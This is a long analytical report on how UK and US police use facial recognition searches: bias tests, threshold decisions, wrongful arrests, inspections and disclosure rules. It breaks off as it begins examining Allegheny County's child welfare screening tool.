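The table groups results by the person in the probe. A false positive harms the person whose custody photograph is wrongly returned, who usually belongs to the same group. NPL calculated who would be wrongly returned as the top candidate at a threshold of 0.70. With equal numbers of probes from each group, Black women made up 37 per cent of these people and white men 4 per cent. When NPL weighted the probes to match national arrest figures, the shares became 9 and 29 per cent. It concluded that the mix of people police search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does. This is an important limit on a laboratory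 test, because the mix depends on police work. The weighted figures are still badly skewed, because Black women made up 9 per cent of the people wrongly returned but only about 1 per cent of the arrests used in the weighting.

The volunteers' photographs were also good, with faces in focus and fully visible, and eyes open and about 200 pixels apart. Police often have only a dark or blurred still. Staffordshire Police told Wilding that it had run searches with composite images, a modern form of the police sketch, and one of the academics behind the composite system said its recognition rates were "very poor". NPL's figures don't apply to searches of that kind.

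### A threshold raised and lowered again

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reported that "at the operational setting used by police" the software returns a true match in over 99 per cent of searches where there is one to find, but it did not give the setting. A hit rate of about 99 per cent fits a threshold of 0.80, but it also fits 0.75, 0.70 and anything lower, and the overall false positive rate was twelve times as high at 0.70 as at 0.80. NPL wrote that thresholds for analysis should fall within the range that police use, which is some reason to think 0.80 is realistic. But Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates policing nationally, refused to disclose the current threshold to them.

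Police had already tried a higher threshold. NPL sent draft findings to the Home Office in March 2024, and officials told ministers about the bias that October, according to *Police* (Jones, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister, Sarah Jones. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. The NPCC then ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller, but reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to NPCC documents, the share of searches producing a potential match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent, and forces felt that "a once effective tactic" had become of limited benefit.

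The fall is surprising given the laboratory results. In NPL's test, even raising the setting from 0.70 to 0.90 reduced the share of correct matches found by only 8 percentage points. If the software worked as well on police photographs as on the volunteers', the stricter setting should have kept nearly all the correct leads, and most of the leads it removed would have been wrong.

If every lead at the higher threshold was correct, and the software found 92 per cent of the people who were in the database, as it did at 0.90, then about 15 per cent of all searches were for someone in the database. At the lower threshold, 56 per cent of searches produced a lead, so on these assumptions at least 41 of every 56 leads, nearly three quarters, pointed only to the wrong people.

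The forces' complaint suggests another explanation, that poor images also lower the scores of correct matches. NPL warned that scores shift with image quality and that police may need to adjust the threshold accordingly. In the extreme case, if all 56 leads were correct, the higher threshold discarded 42 correct leads. The forces would then have had a strong case for reversing the change, though not for accepting the bias that came with the lower threshold.

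The truth probably lies somewhere between the two, and the choice of threshold depends heavily on where. Police could have found out by checking how investigations ended for a few hundred searches that produced leads only at the lower threshold. The documents that Wilding and Boffey quote give the number of leads but not how many were correct. The NPCC therefore knew how many leads were lost at the higher threshold, but apparently not how many of those would have identified the right suspect.

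### How often a match is right

Even at a known threshold, neither the 99 per cent nor the 5.5 per cent is the chance that a match is right. That chance also depends on how many of the faces police search for are in the database. If m is that share and f is the false positive rate, then

probability that a match is right = 0.99m / (0.99m + f(1 − m))

If police run 1,000 searches for Black suspects at a threshold of 0.80, and 100 of those suspects have custody photographs, the software correctly matches 99 of them. It also returns someone in 5.5 per cent of the other 900 searches, which makes about 50 false matches, so 67 per cent of all matches are right. If 500 of the suspects have custody photographs, there are 495 correct matches and about 28 false ones, so 95 per cent are right.

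| Person in the probe | False positive rate at 0.80 | Matches that are right if half the people searched for are in the database | Matches that are right if a tenth are |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | over 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 96% | 73% |
| Black | 5.5% | 95% | 67% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 91% | 53% |

No laboratory can measure m, because it depends on how police use the tool. It will be high if officers mostly search for shoplifters whom local police have arrested before. It falls when they search for first offenders or visitors from abroad, or when they try to identify missing or dead people, as the Home Office says they sometimes do. It may also have changed as the number of searches grew. An officer who once used the tool only for suspects likely to have a criminal record might now use it on every clear CCTV image. The same software, with the same settings, would then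 produce a larger proportion of wrong matches.

The formula assumes that each search returns at most one candidate, which favours the software. NPL assumed lists of up to 200 candidates, while noting that police may use shorter ones. If 20 different people appear on a list, at least 19 of them are not the suspect. Wilding reports that South Wales Police paid damages in November 2025 to a Black man whom officers had wrongly arrested after he came 32nd in a list of suggested matches.

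The 5.5 per cent is probably also too low for the national database, which holds about a hundred times as many images as NPL's, because every extra face is another chance of a false match at the same threshold. The effect on the gap between groups is harder to predict. NPL's database had equal numbers from each group, but most people whom police arrest are white, so white suspects would have many more potential lookalikes in real searches than in the test.

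Poor photographs reduce the number of correct matches. If the software found only half the Black suspects in the database instead of 99 per cent, with the false positive rate unchanged, the 67 per cent in the table would drop to 50. Stored images can be poor as well as probe images. Scottish searches produced matches only about 2 per cent of the time, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*, and a joint review by Scotland's biometrics commissioner and its police inspectorate found that a "sizeable portion" of recent custody images were unusable for facial matching. The Scottish figure may count only matches that officers confirmed, so it isn't directly comparable with the 56 per cent, but it is far below what NPL found with clear photographs.

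### Officers as the safeguard

The Home Office answers most of this by saying that no one acts on the software's output alone. According to its summary, a trained user and an investigating officer must both look at each potential match, a match is intelligence and not evidence, and officers must seek corroboration. The Home Office said these safeguards had "always been in place", and ministers repeated the assurance to Parliament during 2026. In March, Jones also said that the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds, and that a chief constable sets one for all forces on behalf of the NPCC.

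If officers do check thoroughly, a fairly low threshold is defensible. A detective investigating a rape may sensibly prefer ten candidates, nine of whom can quickly be ruled out, to an empty list. And officers must be discarding many false matches, or complaints would presumably be much more common. The NPCC's documents recorded that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. (Wilding does not say which database South Wales Police searched, so that case may not contradict them.)

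But NPL placed the officers' judgment outside the scope of its test, so its results are not evidence for the assurance. That judgment is also harder than it sounds, because the software searches 19 million photographs for the faces most like the probe, and an operator could easily mistake one of the false candidates for the suspect. The lack of reported arrests is not strong evidence either, because forces can report only the mistakes they recognise, and a person whom officers arrest and release may never learn that a face search was involved. The police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, said that the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design", DIGIT reported.

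A month later, in January 2026, Hampshire officers arrested Alvi Choudhury at his home in Southampton. Thames Valley Police wanted him for a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. Choudhury, a 26-year-old British Asian software engineer, had been working at the time of the burglary and had never been there. According to Wilding, he spent ten hours in a cell before Thames Valley officers showed him a picture of the suspect, another South Asian man. Choudhury asked whether the picture looked anything like him, and the officers laughed at how little it did.

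Choudhury learned about the face search a week later, after he had complained. The force wrote that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but decided that this wasn't racial profiling because officers had compared the images themselves before arresting him. That reasoning is weak because the two men didn't resemble each other. A careful comparison should have stopped the arrest, and a cursory one would not have protected him against the possible bias that the force acknowledged. Officers could also easily have investigated his alibi before travelling to his home.

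Choudhury's photograph dated from 2021, when someone attacked him on a night out and police mistook him for a suspect. They released him without charge but kept the picture. A judge had ruled in 2012 that police were unlawfully keeping photographs of people released without charge, and in 2021 the biometrics commissioner found that forces were still keeping most custody images indefinitely. NPL could not have detected this problem, because even software that works perfectly will search whatever photographs police have kept.

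### What inspectors found in November 2026

When the Home Office published NPL's results in December 2025, it asked the police inspectorate, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), to examine how forces were using the searches. Ministers wanted to know whether the bias had affected people and whether there had been, or were "likely to have been", in Jones's words, "any wrongful arrests".

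The inspectors examined the probe images that users had submitted and checked whether investigators understood what a match meant. NPL could do neither because it ran its searches in batches without an operator.

HMICFRS published its findings in November 2026. Some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence rather than evidence, or that they had to make further enquiries before taking enforcement action. Others knew but "didn't always carry out enough corroborative enquiries" (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026). In a small number of cases, officers relied on the results so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Users had searched with blurred images and pictures containing several faces, and forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted.

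These findings contradict the Home Office's assurance. The rules were in place, as ministers had said, but some of the people meant to follow them did not know what they were. The Home Office had also said that police had reissued their training and guidance in response to NPL's results, so the misunderstanding seems to have persisted even after that, at least in some forces.

CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports figures from the inspection showing that forces made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. CaraComp sells face comparison software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the total fits the Home Office's estimate of 25,000 searches a month.

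A 74 per cent return rate has the same ambiguity as the earlier fall from 56 to 14, so it doesn't establish that the searches succeeded. If the software returned someone in only 2.7 per cent of searches for people who weren't in the database, then about three quarters of all the people searched for were in it, and nearly every lead included the right person. If it returned someone in half of those searches, which is possible with a low threshold and 19 million photographs, then only about half of the people searched for were in the database, and a third of the leads contained only the wrong people.

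It is difficult to judge how common the bad cases were, because the coverage of the inspection mentions "some investigators" and "a small number of cases" without giving the number of cases the inspectors examined or the number that had problems. About 216,000 searches returned a possible match that year, so if officers acted improperly after even 1 in 100 of them, more than 2,000 investigations would be affected. The inspectors warned that people "could be incorrectly identified or arrested", but that warning doesn't include a number for the actual arrests the minister asked about.

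Such a number is hard to produce partly because records are missing. CaraComp lists missing records among the inspection's findings, and Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch told reporters that people could become suspects without realising why, because police were not logging their use of the software. If a case file doesn't mention the search, an inspector who picks that file sees an arrest with no apparent connection to facial recognition. An inspector who starts from the database's own search records can find the search but may not be able to trace the arrest that followed. Either way, the audit is most likely to miss the cases with the worst records, so the rate of problems in the files that inspectors do examine could understate the true rate.

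### Regulators who were told late

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, began auditing police use of facial recognition before it knew about NPL's findings. In August 2025 it published a summary of its first audit, which covered live and retrospective use by South Wales and Gwent police (ICO, 2025). The Home Office had received NPL's final report in April but did not tell the ICO until late November, about a week before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this "disappointing", given the office's regular meetings with the Home Office and police bodies.

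The delay limited what an auditor would know to check. An auditor who knew that false matches were much more common for Black women at some thresholds could have asked a force which threshold it used and chosen to review files from searches for Black women. Without that knowledge, the auditor would probably have checked whether the force had completed an equality assessment, which the force may have written without seeing the test results.

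In further audits in 2026, the ICO examined retrospective searches at Leicestershire Police, as it explained in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), and live cameras at Essex Police, which had already paused them over possible accuracy and bias problems. In August it published lessons for all forces. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* quotes the ICO's finding that forces met expected standards in some areas but that compliance "remains inconsistent overall". The ICO asked for clearer senior responsibility, better training, and records of where images come from, how staff use them and who receives them.

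Forces complied less well on retrospective searches than on live cameras, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. This may be because live cameras attract more attention. Journalists and campaigners can watch them in the street, and academics observed the Metropolitan Police's early trials. Database searches take place at a desk, and the person whose photograph comes up is not there to object.

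The ICO's audits and the HMICFRS inspection found overlapping weaknesses in training and record-keeping, which makes both sets of findings more credible. But they address different questions, so a force could satisfy the ICO by documenting every image properly and still arrest people on weak evidence. Choudhury's case might have raised concerns under either approach, because police kept his photograph, which is a data protection matter, and failed to check his alibi, which is a matter of police work.

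The government's main technical remedy is a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. Jones said that NPL had tested it and found settings with no statistically significant bias, and that police would try it in operation before deciding on a national rollout. The new algorithm may well be a large improvement. Cognitec also had a newer version, 5.9, than the 5.5 that police were using, and the company told Biometric Update, in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, that later versions had much less bias.

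A finding of "no statistically significant bias" does not rule out real bias, though. In the Cognitec test, NPL also found that the differences in false positives at 0.85 were not statistically significant, although the observed rate was 1.2 per cent for Black women and zero for white women. A test with a few hundred volunteers can miss a real difference of that size. The finding also helps only if police use the settings that were tested. In 2024 they had a setting with much less bias but gave it up within weeks because it produced too few leads, and they could do the same with Idemia's software. Better software would lower f, but it would not stop investigators from mistaking a match for evidence.

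On 4 November 2026, a week before HMICFRS reported, the government said it would legislate. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, 2026) announced an independent watchdog to oversee police use of current and future technologies. HMICFRS also wants a clearer legal framework. It found no comprehensive statute on face searches and some confusion among forces about the legal basis for these searches.

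A new body would not automatically be better informed than the old ones. In 2014 the first biometrics commissioner, Alastair MacGregor, asked police to keep him informed about plans for face searches. As Wilding recounts, MacGregor learned at a meeting three months later that police had already uploaded 12 million custody photographs and that the search function had gone live five days earlier. Eleven years later the ICO had a similar experience with NPL's results. William Webster, the current commissioner, said in response to those results that oversight depends on timely publication of research and that regulators need prompt information about bias.

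To avoid the same position, the watchdog would need a legal right to see test results when the Home Office gets them and to know the threshold in force. It would also need access to records of individual searches and the investigations that followed. It could then draw a random sample of searches that returned a candidate and find out how many led to the right person, a check the NPCC seems not to have made in 2024. Forces would first have to log the searches and record how each investigation ended.

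## Face recognition in US police investigations: tested software, undisclosed use

US police search for faces in mugshots, driving licence photographs and, if they use Clearview AI, billions of pictures copied from social media and other websites. Clearview has told potential investors that 3,100 police departments use its tools, more than a sixth of all US law enforcement agencies. The US government tests this kind of software on a far larger scale than Britain does, but most of what the public knows about how police use it comes from journalists and lawsuits.

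### What NIST tests

Developers submit prototype algorithms to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, and the agency runs them as black boxes. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) used 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people, taken in fairly controlled conditions. It also used three smaller, less controlled sets: 200,000 side views, 3.2 million webcam images and 2.5 million photos by press and amateur photographers.

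In "identification" mode, one of two modes in which NIST scores algorithms, the software returns only candidates that score above a threshold (*Face Recognition Vendor Test*, 2021). The leading algorithms missed between 0.10 and 0.15 per cent of the people they should have found when the threshold was set so that one in a thousand searches for someone outside the database returned a false candidate, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), whose algorithm British police plan to try, reported first place in every mugshot scenario in the latest round, including one with 12 million people in the database, according to ID Tech's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026).

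In "investigation" mode, NIST sets the threshold to zero and assumes that someone will review a set number of top candidates. This is closer to the way many US detectives work. But because the threshold is zero, every search for someone outside the database returns a full list of wrong people. NIST can measure how often the right person appears on the list, but it doesn't test whether an examiner would pick that person, or would notice when the right person isn't on it.

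The test images also differ from those police use. NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences used no surveillance video images, and NIST warned that the study did not capture differences that might occur in them. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told reporters for The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) that nobody had independently tested the technology as police typically use it, with poor surveillance images and an officer choosing one candidate from a list.

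### What reporters found in police records

For *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), Washington Post reporters spent six months requesting records from more than 100 police departments that had publicly acknowledged using the software. More than 40 sent some data, but only 30 sent arrest reports and warrants, which covered more than 1,000 investigations over four years. The reporters compared these with public court records and contacted defendants or their lawyers where they could. The vast majority of those they reached did not know that police had used face recognition.

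Officers often described face recognition searches as something else. Police in Pflugerville, Texas, wrote that they had learned a suspect's name "by utilization of investigative databases". In Evansville, Indiana, they said they had recognised a man from his tattoos, long hair and earlier booking photographs.

Reporters could count searches in Miami because police there had kept detailed logs since 2020. Officers made 2,500 searches over four years, in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. Only 1 in 16 of the people arrested had been told about the software, though the true share may be somewhat higher because reporters could not contact everyone. In some of these cases, officers had used the software only to find a known suspect's social media accounts.

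In January 2025 the newspaper reported on whether police had other evidence before making an arrest. Reporters identified 75 departments that used face recognition, and 40 shared records of cases that led to arrests. Records from 17 of the 40 lacked enough detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the other 23, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own rules.

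Fifteen of 23 is nearly two thirds, but the low response makes it a poor estimate for US police in general. The share among all 75 departments would be 20 per cent if none of the other 52 had made an uncorroborated arrest, and 89 per cent if all of them had. The missing departments may well be worse, since departments that keep good records and release them are probably more careful. The figure also counts any department with at least one uncorroborated arrest, so it depends on how many searches each department ran and does not give the proportion of arrests that lacked evidence.

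### How Detroit police came to arrest Robert Williams

A lawsuit by Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb, brought out the details of one case. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented him, set out his account in the *First Amended Complaint* (2023). The complaint is one side's version, but James Craig, the police chief at the time, conceded some of its main points, and the city later settled.

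In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The cameras filmed him from above in poor light and never got a clear view of his face. A salesperson had talked to him face to face for about 25 seconds. The police did nothing for five months, and then a detective had a still from the video sent to the Michigan State Police for a face search. Detroit had no policy on such searches, so nobody was required to check whether the picture was good enough.

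The state's software returned hundreds of possible matches. A trained examiner chose Williams and later testified that she "loved his facial hair growth pattern". The picture she matched came from an expired driving licence. The state also had a newer photograph of Williams, which had not come up as a likely match. That should have raised doubts, because the newer one was presumably closer to how he looked at the time of the theft.

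The state police sent Detroit his name without the similarity score or the other candidates. They printed a warning in capital letters that the result was neither a positive identification nor probable cause, the level of evidence police need for an arrest.

Donald Bussa, the detective who took over in May 2019, tried and failed to get employees who had been in the shop to view photographs. He turned to a security contractor who had only watched the video. Another detective told her that face recognition had already produced a match. She compared six photographs with a still she had brought and picked Williams. Bussa wrote his warrant request the same day.

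| Part of the investigation | What happened | What Bussa told the magistrate |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | Dark and blurred, with the face turned away and partly hidden by a cap | Police had sent video and stills for facial recognition |
| Search | An examiner chose an expired licence photograph from hundreds of candidates | The search "came back with a hit" for Williams |
| Line-up | A contractor who had never seen the thief compared photographs with a still | A woman had identified Williams from six photographs |
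| Eyewitnesses | Nobody who was in the shop viewed the photographs | Nothing |

A sergeant with no investigative experience approved the request. Neither the prosecutor nor the magistrate received the video. In September 2019 Detroit stopped allowing face searches for non-violent thefts, but the warrant stayed in force, and officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters the following January. He spent about 30 hours in custody. When two investigators showed him the still, he held it up beside his face, and they realised he was not the thief. He had been driving home from work, outside Detroit, during the theft, but nobody had checked where he was.

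### The known cases and the missing ones

By spring 2026 the ACLU had counted 14 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested because of false face matches. Yu and Wessler name all 14 in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. Their list leaves out Alain Vizcay Osorio, who is suing a Kentucky detective, and Jason Vernau, a Miami businessman, so the known total is at least 16.

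Vernau spent three days in jail in 2024 over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque after a bank investigator sent police a clip of the wrong customer. The clip showed Vernau, who had cashed a legitimate $1,500 cheque at the same branch on the same day. The software identified him correctly, so an accuracy test would count the search as a success.

Many of the others had unusually strong proof of innocence. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man New York police were looking for. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother accused of bank thefts around Fargo, had never been to North Dakota, according to her complaint. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the charges after she produced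 bank records showing that she was in Tennessee. She had spent about six months in custody, some of it while Tennessee dealt with unrelated alleged probation violations.

An innocent person who lived near the crime, resembled the culprit and could not remember where he was that day would have much more trouble clearing his name. Christopher Gatlin was close to that position. Police in St. Louis arrested him for an assault committed eight months earlier, after running a face recognition search on a blurred picture of a man in a hood and a surgical mask. He thinks he was at home but cannot prove it. He spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. Prosecutors dropped the case only after a judge watched a recording of the line-up, in which a detective steered a brain-injured victim towards Gatlin's photograph. Because wrongful arrests like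 this are harder to expose, the 16 known cases are probably a fraction of the total, but nobody knows how large a fraction.

Line-ups contributed to at least seven of the wrongful arrests on the ACLU's list. If an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the five other people in a line-up, a witness who guesses will pick him one time in six. But if software has chosen a suspect from millions of faces because he looks like the culprit, the witness will probably pick him whether or not he is guilty. So the line-up mostly repeats what the police already had from the search. The same is true when a detective compares the suspect's face with the culprit's by eye.

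### The police argument

Police say face recognition solves crimes that would otherwise go unsolved. They credit it with helping to identify people who attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, though federal investigators also gathered location data and social media posts in that case. The Michigan State Police argue that a ban would force examiners into slow and costly comparisons of images by hand. James White, who succeeded Craig as Detroit's police chief, told a public meeting in 2023 that solved cases had comforted victims, according to the local news outlet BridgeDetroit.

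On this view, the wrongful arrests are failures of investigation. Craig called the work on the Williams case "clearly sloppy", and the record supports him. An alibi check would probably have prevented the arrest, as similar checks would have in most of the known cases. But if the investigation is the safeguard, NIST's results cannot show that the whole process is safe, because NIST does not test detectives. Craig estimated that the technology, used alone, would misidentify people 96 per cent of the time. If he was even roughly right, detectives provide almost all the protection.

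The software's part is also hard to separate from the detective's, because the software supplies lookalikes, which make the detective's usual ways of confirming a suspect less reliable. Written warnings have not solved this problem. In most of the known wrongful arrests, according to the ACLU of Maryland, police had been warned that a match was not enough.

Like the errors, the benefits are poorly documented. Detroit's police department says it has no figures on how often a search has led to an arrest or conviction. Miami's 186 arrests include cases in which the victim already knew the suspect, so the total overstates how many people the police found because of the software.

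### Why courts seldom examine a match

US judges examine a method's reliability when a party offers its results as evidence. Police treat a face match as a lead, then arrest the person on other evidence, often a line-up that the match prompted. The prosecutor presents the line-up in court and doesn't need to mention the search. Several departments told The Washington Post that they never arrest anyone on a match alone and so don't have to disclose it. In Coral Springs, Florida, every search result came with the instruction "Please do not document this investigative lead". Clearview's contracts with several departments forbid using its results as evidence in court.

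*Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 Supreme Court ruling, requires prosecutors to give defendants information that would help to prove their innocence. Courts disagree about whether this covers face recognition searches, and prosecutors cannot disclose searches they do not know about. The state attorney for Miami-Dade County said Miami police had not told her office about the searches in the vast majority of cases.

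A judge who issues a warrant usually sees only what the officer writes. Face recognition software led a Louisiana detective to Quran Reid, a Georgia man who said he had never been to Louisiana, but the detective wrote that the lead came from a "credible source". In Florida, the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in Robert Dillon's case alleges that an officer left out the picture's poor quality and a search of licence plate cameras suggesting that Dillon's vehicles were not in the county around the time of the crime.

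Courts have ruled differently on such omissions. An Ohio trial judge suppressed evidence in a case where the detective had concealed a face search from the judge who issued the warrant, but an appeals court reversed the order in September 2025, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Osorio's suit against a detective in Florence or to grant the detective immunity at that stage. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge saw good reason to believe that the detective would not have obtained the warrant if he had fully explained how he reached his conclusion.

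The Washington Post's records already included four arrests by Florence police that lacked independent corroboration. The local prosecutor had defended the practice, saying officers must be allowed "to use common sense". Osorio could challenge it only after he had gone to jail and prosecutors had dropped the charges.

*State v. Arteaga* is the leading decision on disclosure before trial. Police investigating a 2019 armed robbery in New Jersey had the New York Police Department run a face search, which helped them identify Francisco Arteaga. His lawyer asked for the algorithm's error rate, the full list of possible matches and the qualifications of the person who chose Arteaga from it. Those requests cover most of what a court would need to judge the search. A lower court denied them, but in June 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that Arteaga had a right to information about the technology's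 use.

The ruling set a precedent only in New Jersey, and Arteaga did not get the information because the New York police declined to hand it over. The prosecutors reduced the charges against Arteaga, who had by then spent four years in jail awaiting trial. He pleaded guilty to second-degree robbery because he wanted to get back to his children, but he maintains that he is innocent.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which officials may now shelve, would not close this gap because it covers only AI output that a party offers as evidence. It would not have applied to the search that led police to Williams unless prosecutors had presented the match at trial.

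The American Bar Association called the proposed rule redundant because existing rules on expert testimony already cover such analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The drafting committee planned a small conference for the autumn of 2026. The earliest any version could take effect was more than three years away, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

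### The Detroit settlement

The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy* lists the terms of Williams's June 2024 settlement. Detroit police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face match, or because of a line-up that directly followed one. They may not hold a line-up based on a match unless independent and reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime. Williams received $300,000, and the city agreed to officer training and an audit of every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

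Detroit had already tried weaker controls. From 2019 its rules limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, and required an analyst and a supervisor to approve each match and weekly reports to the civilian Board of Police Commissioners. Those rules were in force when officers arrested Woodruff in 2023. The detective knew that witnesses had not described the carjacker as pregnant but did not go back and ask them, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. The line-up shown to the victim included the same photograph of Woodruff that the software had matched, which White compared to including "a suspect's twin". White then required two captains to review every warrant request that involved face recognition. The 2024 settlement goes further by requiring evidence that does not depend on the suspect's face.

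The new rules seem to have led Detroit police to use face recognition less. They made about 100 searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to figures the department gave BridgeDetroit. Only one of the nine produced a lead. Some of the searches that officers no longer make would probably have led to wrongful arrests, and others might have helped to solve violent crimes, but the department lacks the data on outcomes needed to tell how many of each.

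The audit of past cases could have supplied some of that information. A police spokesperson confirmed in spring 2026 that it was complete, but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings. Anyone who reviewed every warrant obtained with face recognition presumably at least counted the arrests that followed. Until the city releases the results, the public cannot know whether the audit found other people like Williams, or whether anyone told them.

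### Duties to record and disclose searches

Detroit's reports to its police board give the number of searches, the type of crime, the race and sex of the person sought, and whether the search produced a lead. Board members can use the reports to check whether officers use face recognition only for the permitted crimes, but they would need the case file to check whether a detective corroborated a match.

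As of January 2025, only seven states had laws that explicitly required police or prosecutors to disclose face searches to the public or the accused. Such laws can work. After Colorado passed one in 2022, police in Arvada disclosed every use, according to records they gave to The Washington Post. Indiana has enacted a protection similar to Detroit's rule on line-ups, and a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

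Miami police and prosecutors also promised clearer disclosure after reporters shared their findings. But the prosecutors would not commit to reviewing the 186 arrests the reporters had identified, saying that work on future policy was more important. One reviewer spending two hours on each file could have read them all in about nine weeks.

Records are harder to follow when one organisation runs the search and another makes the arrest. The Michigan State Police ran searches on behalf of Detroit, the New York police on behalf of New Jersey, and an investigator in West Fargo on behalf of Fargo police in their case against Lipps. Officers in Austin and San Francisco, where local rules banned face recognition, secretly asked neighbouring agencies to run searches for them. An auditor would need the search log from one agency and the arrest file from the other. When BridgeDetroit asked the Michigan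 State Police how many searches they had run for Detroit since 2020, the state quoted $1,000 to produce the records.

Sometimes no police force has a log of the search. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, spent six months in jail over bank withdrawals in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Yu and Wessler recount that a bank investigator had emailed the suspect's picture to a list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with her name. The bank investigator told police in one county that the identification came from face recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her. A law requiring police to log their own searches would not have captured this one.

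## The Allegheny child welfare score: a much-reviewed tool and the errors found in its records

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, kept the kind of records that many US police departments lacked, and its Department of Human Services (DHS) shared them with outside researchers. The records cover calls to a hotline about possible child abuse or neglect. Staff decide whether to send an investigator to each family, and since August 2016 the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) has given them a risk score to use in that decision. Outside experts reviewed the tool's ethics, accuracy and effects, but researchers published evidence of wrong scores only after examining individual calls. They found that the software had shown these scores to staff during its first year and a half.

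### How a call gets its score

The law requires the county to investigate some reports, such as those of sexual abuse. Staff can choose whether to investigate most of the others, which allege neglect or a risk of harm. In 2017 these made up 11,751 of the hotline's 15,768 reports, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). A caseworker known as a call screener spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, questioning the caller and searching county databases. The screener recommends whether to investigate and runs the tool, and a supervisor decides.

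The tool uses more than 100 facts about each child and the adults around them, from 21 sources that include past child welfare cases, jail bookings and publicly funded mental health treatment. The first version, which the county used until November 2018, contained two statistical models. One estimated the chance that a judge would remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated. The other estimated the chance of a new report within two years if it did not. The software converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and showed staff only the highest of all the scores for the children in the report.

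A removal score of 18 or more for any child produced a "mandatory screen-in" flag, which meant that the county should investigate. But supervisors could override the flag by giving a written reason, and often did. While the first version was in use, the county investigated 61 per cent of flagged reports and 31 per cent of low-scoring reports.

Neither the investigators nor the courts saw the score. The investigators' findings are therefore a better check on the tool than hospital diagnoses are on a sepsis alert, because clinicians see the alert before they treat the patient.

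### What the outside reviews examined

Before launch, the county commissioned an ethics review from Eileen Gambrill of Berkeley and Tim Dare of Auckland. They found the tool ethically appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. They reasoned that any system will sometimes lead to investigations of the wrong families, so the county should ask whether the tool does this less often than existing practice. The standard is sensible, but whether the tool meets it depends on the scores that staff see, and staff had not yet used the tool.

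The first accuracy figure the county published was too high because of how the developers had split their data for testing. The corrected area under the curve was 0.70, and the second version of the tool reached 0.76.

A model that predicts removals may partly be predicting the agency's own behaviour, since removals follow its investigations. The county replies that a judge decides whether to remove a child, and that parents, children and the agency all have lawyers. The developers also compared the scores with hospital records, which the agency does not control. The rate of hospital treatment for self-inflicted injury or suicide was 0.65 per cent among children with the top removal score and 0.03 per cent among those with the lowest. Coston and colleagues call this kind of comparison a test of predictive validity, which is whether a measure predicts a related later outcome.

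The hospital comparison is good evidence that the score identifies children in difficulty, but weaker evidence that the county should investigate their parents. Allegheny County DHS says many of the flagged children are older and have long histories with the agency, but that the current allegation doesn't seem like abuse or neglect to staff. The agency has considered directing these children to other kinds of support.

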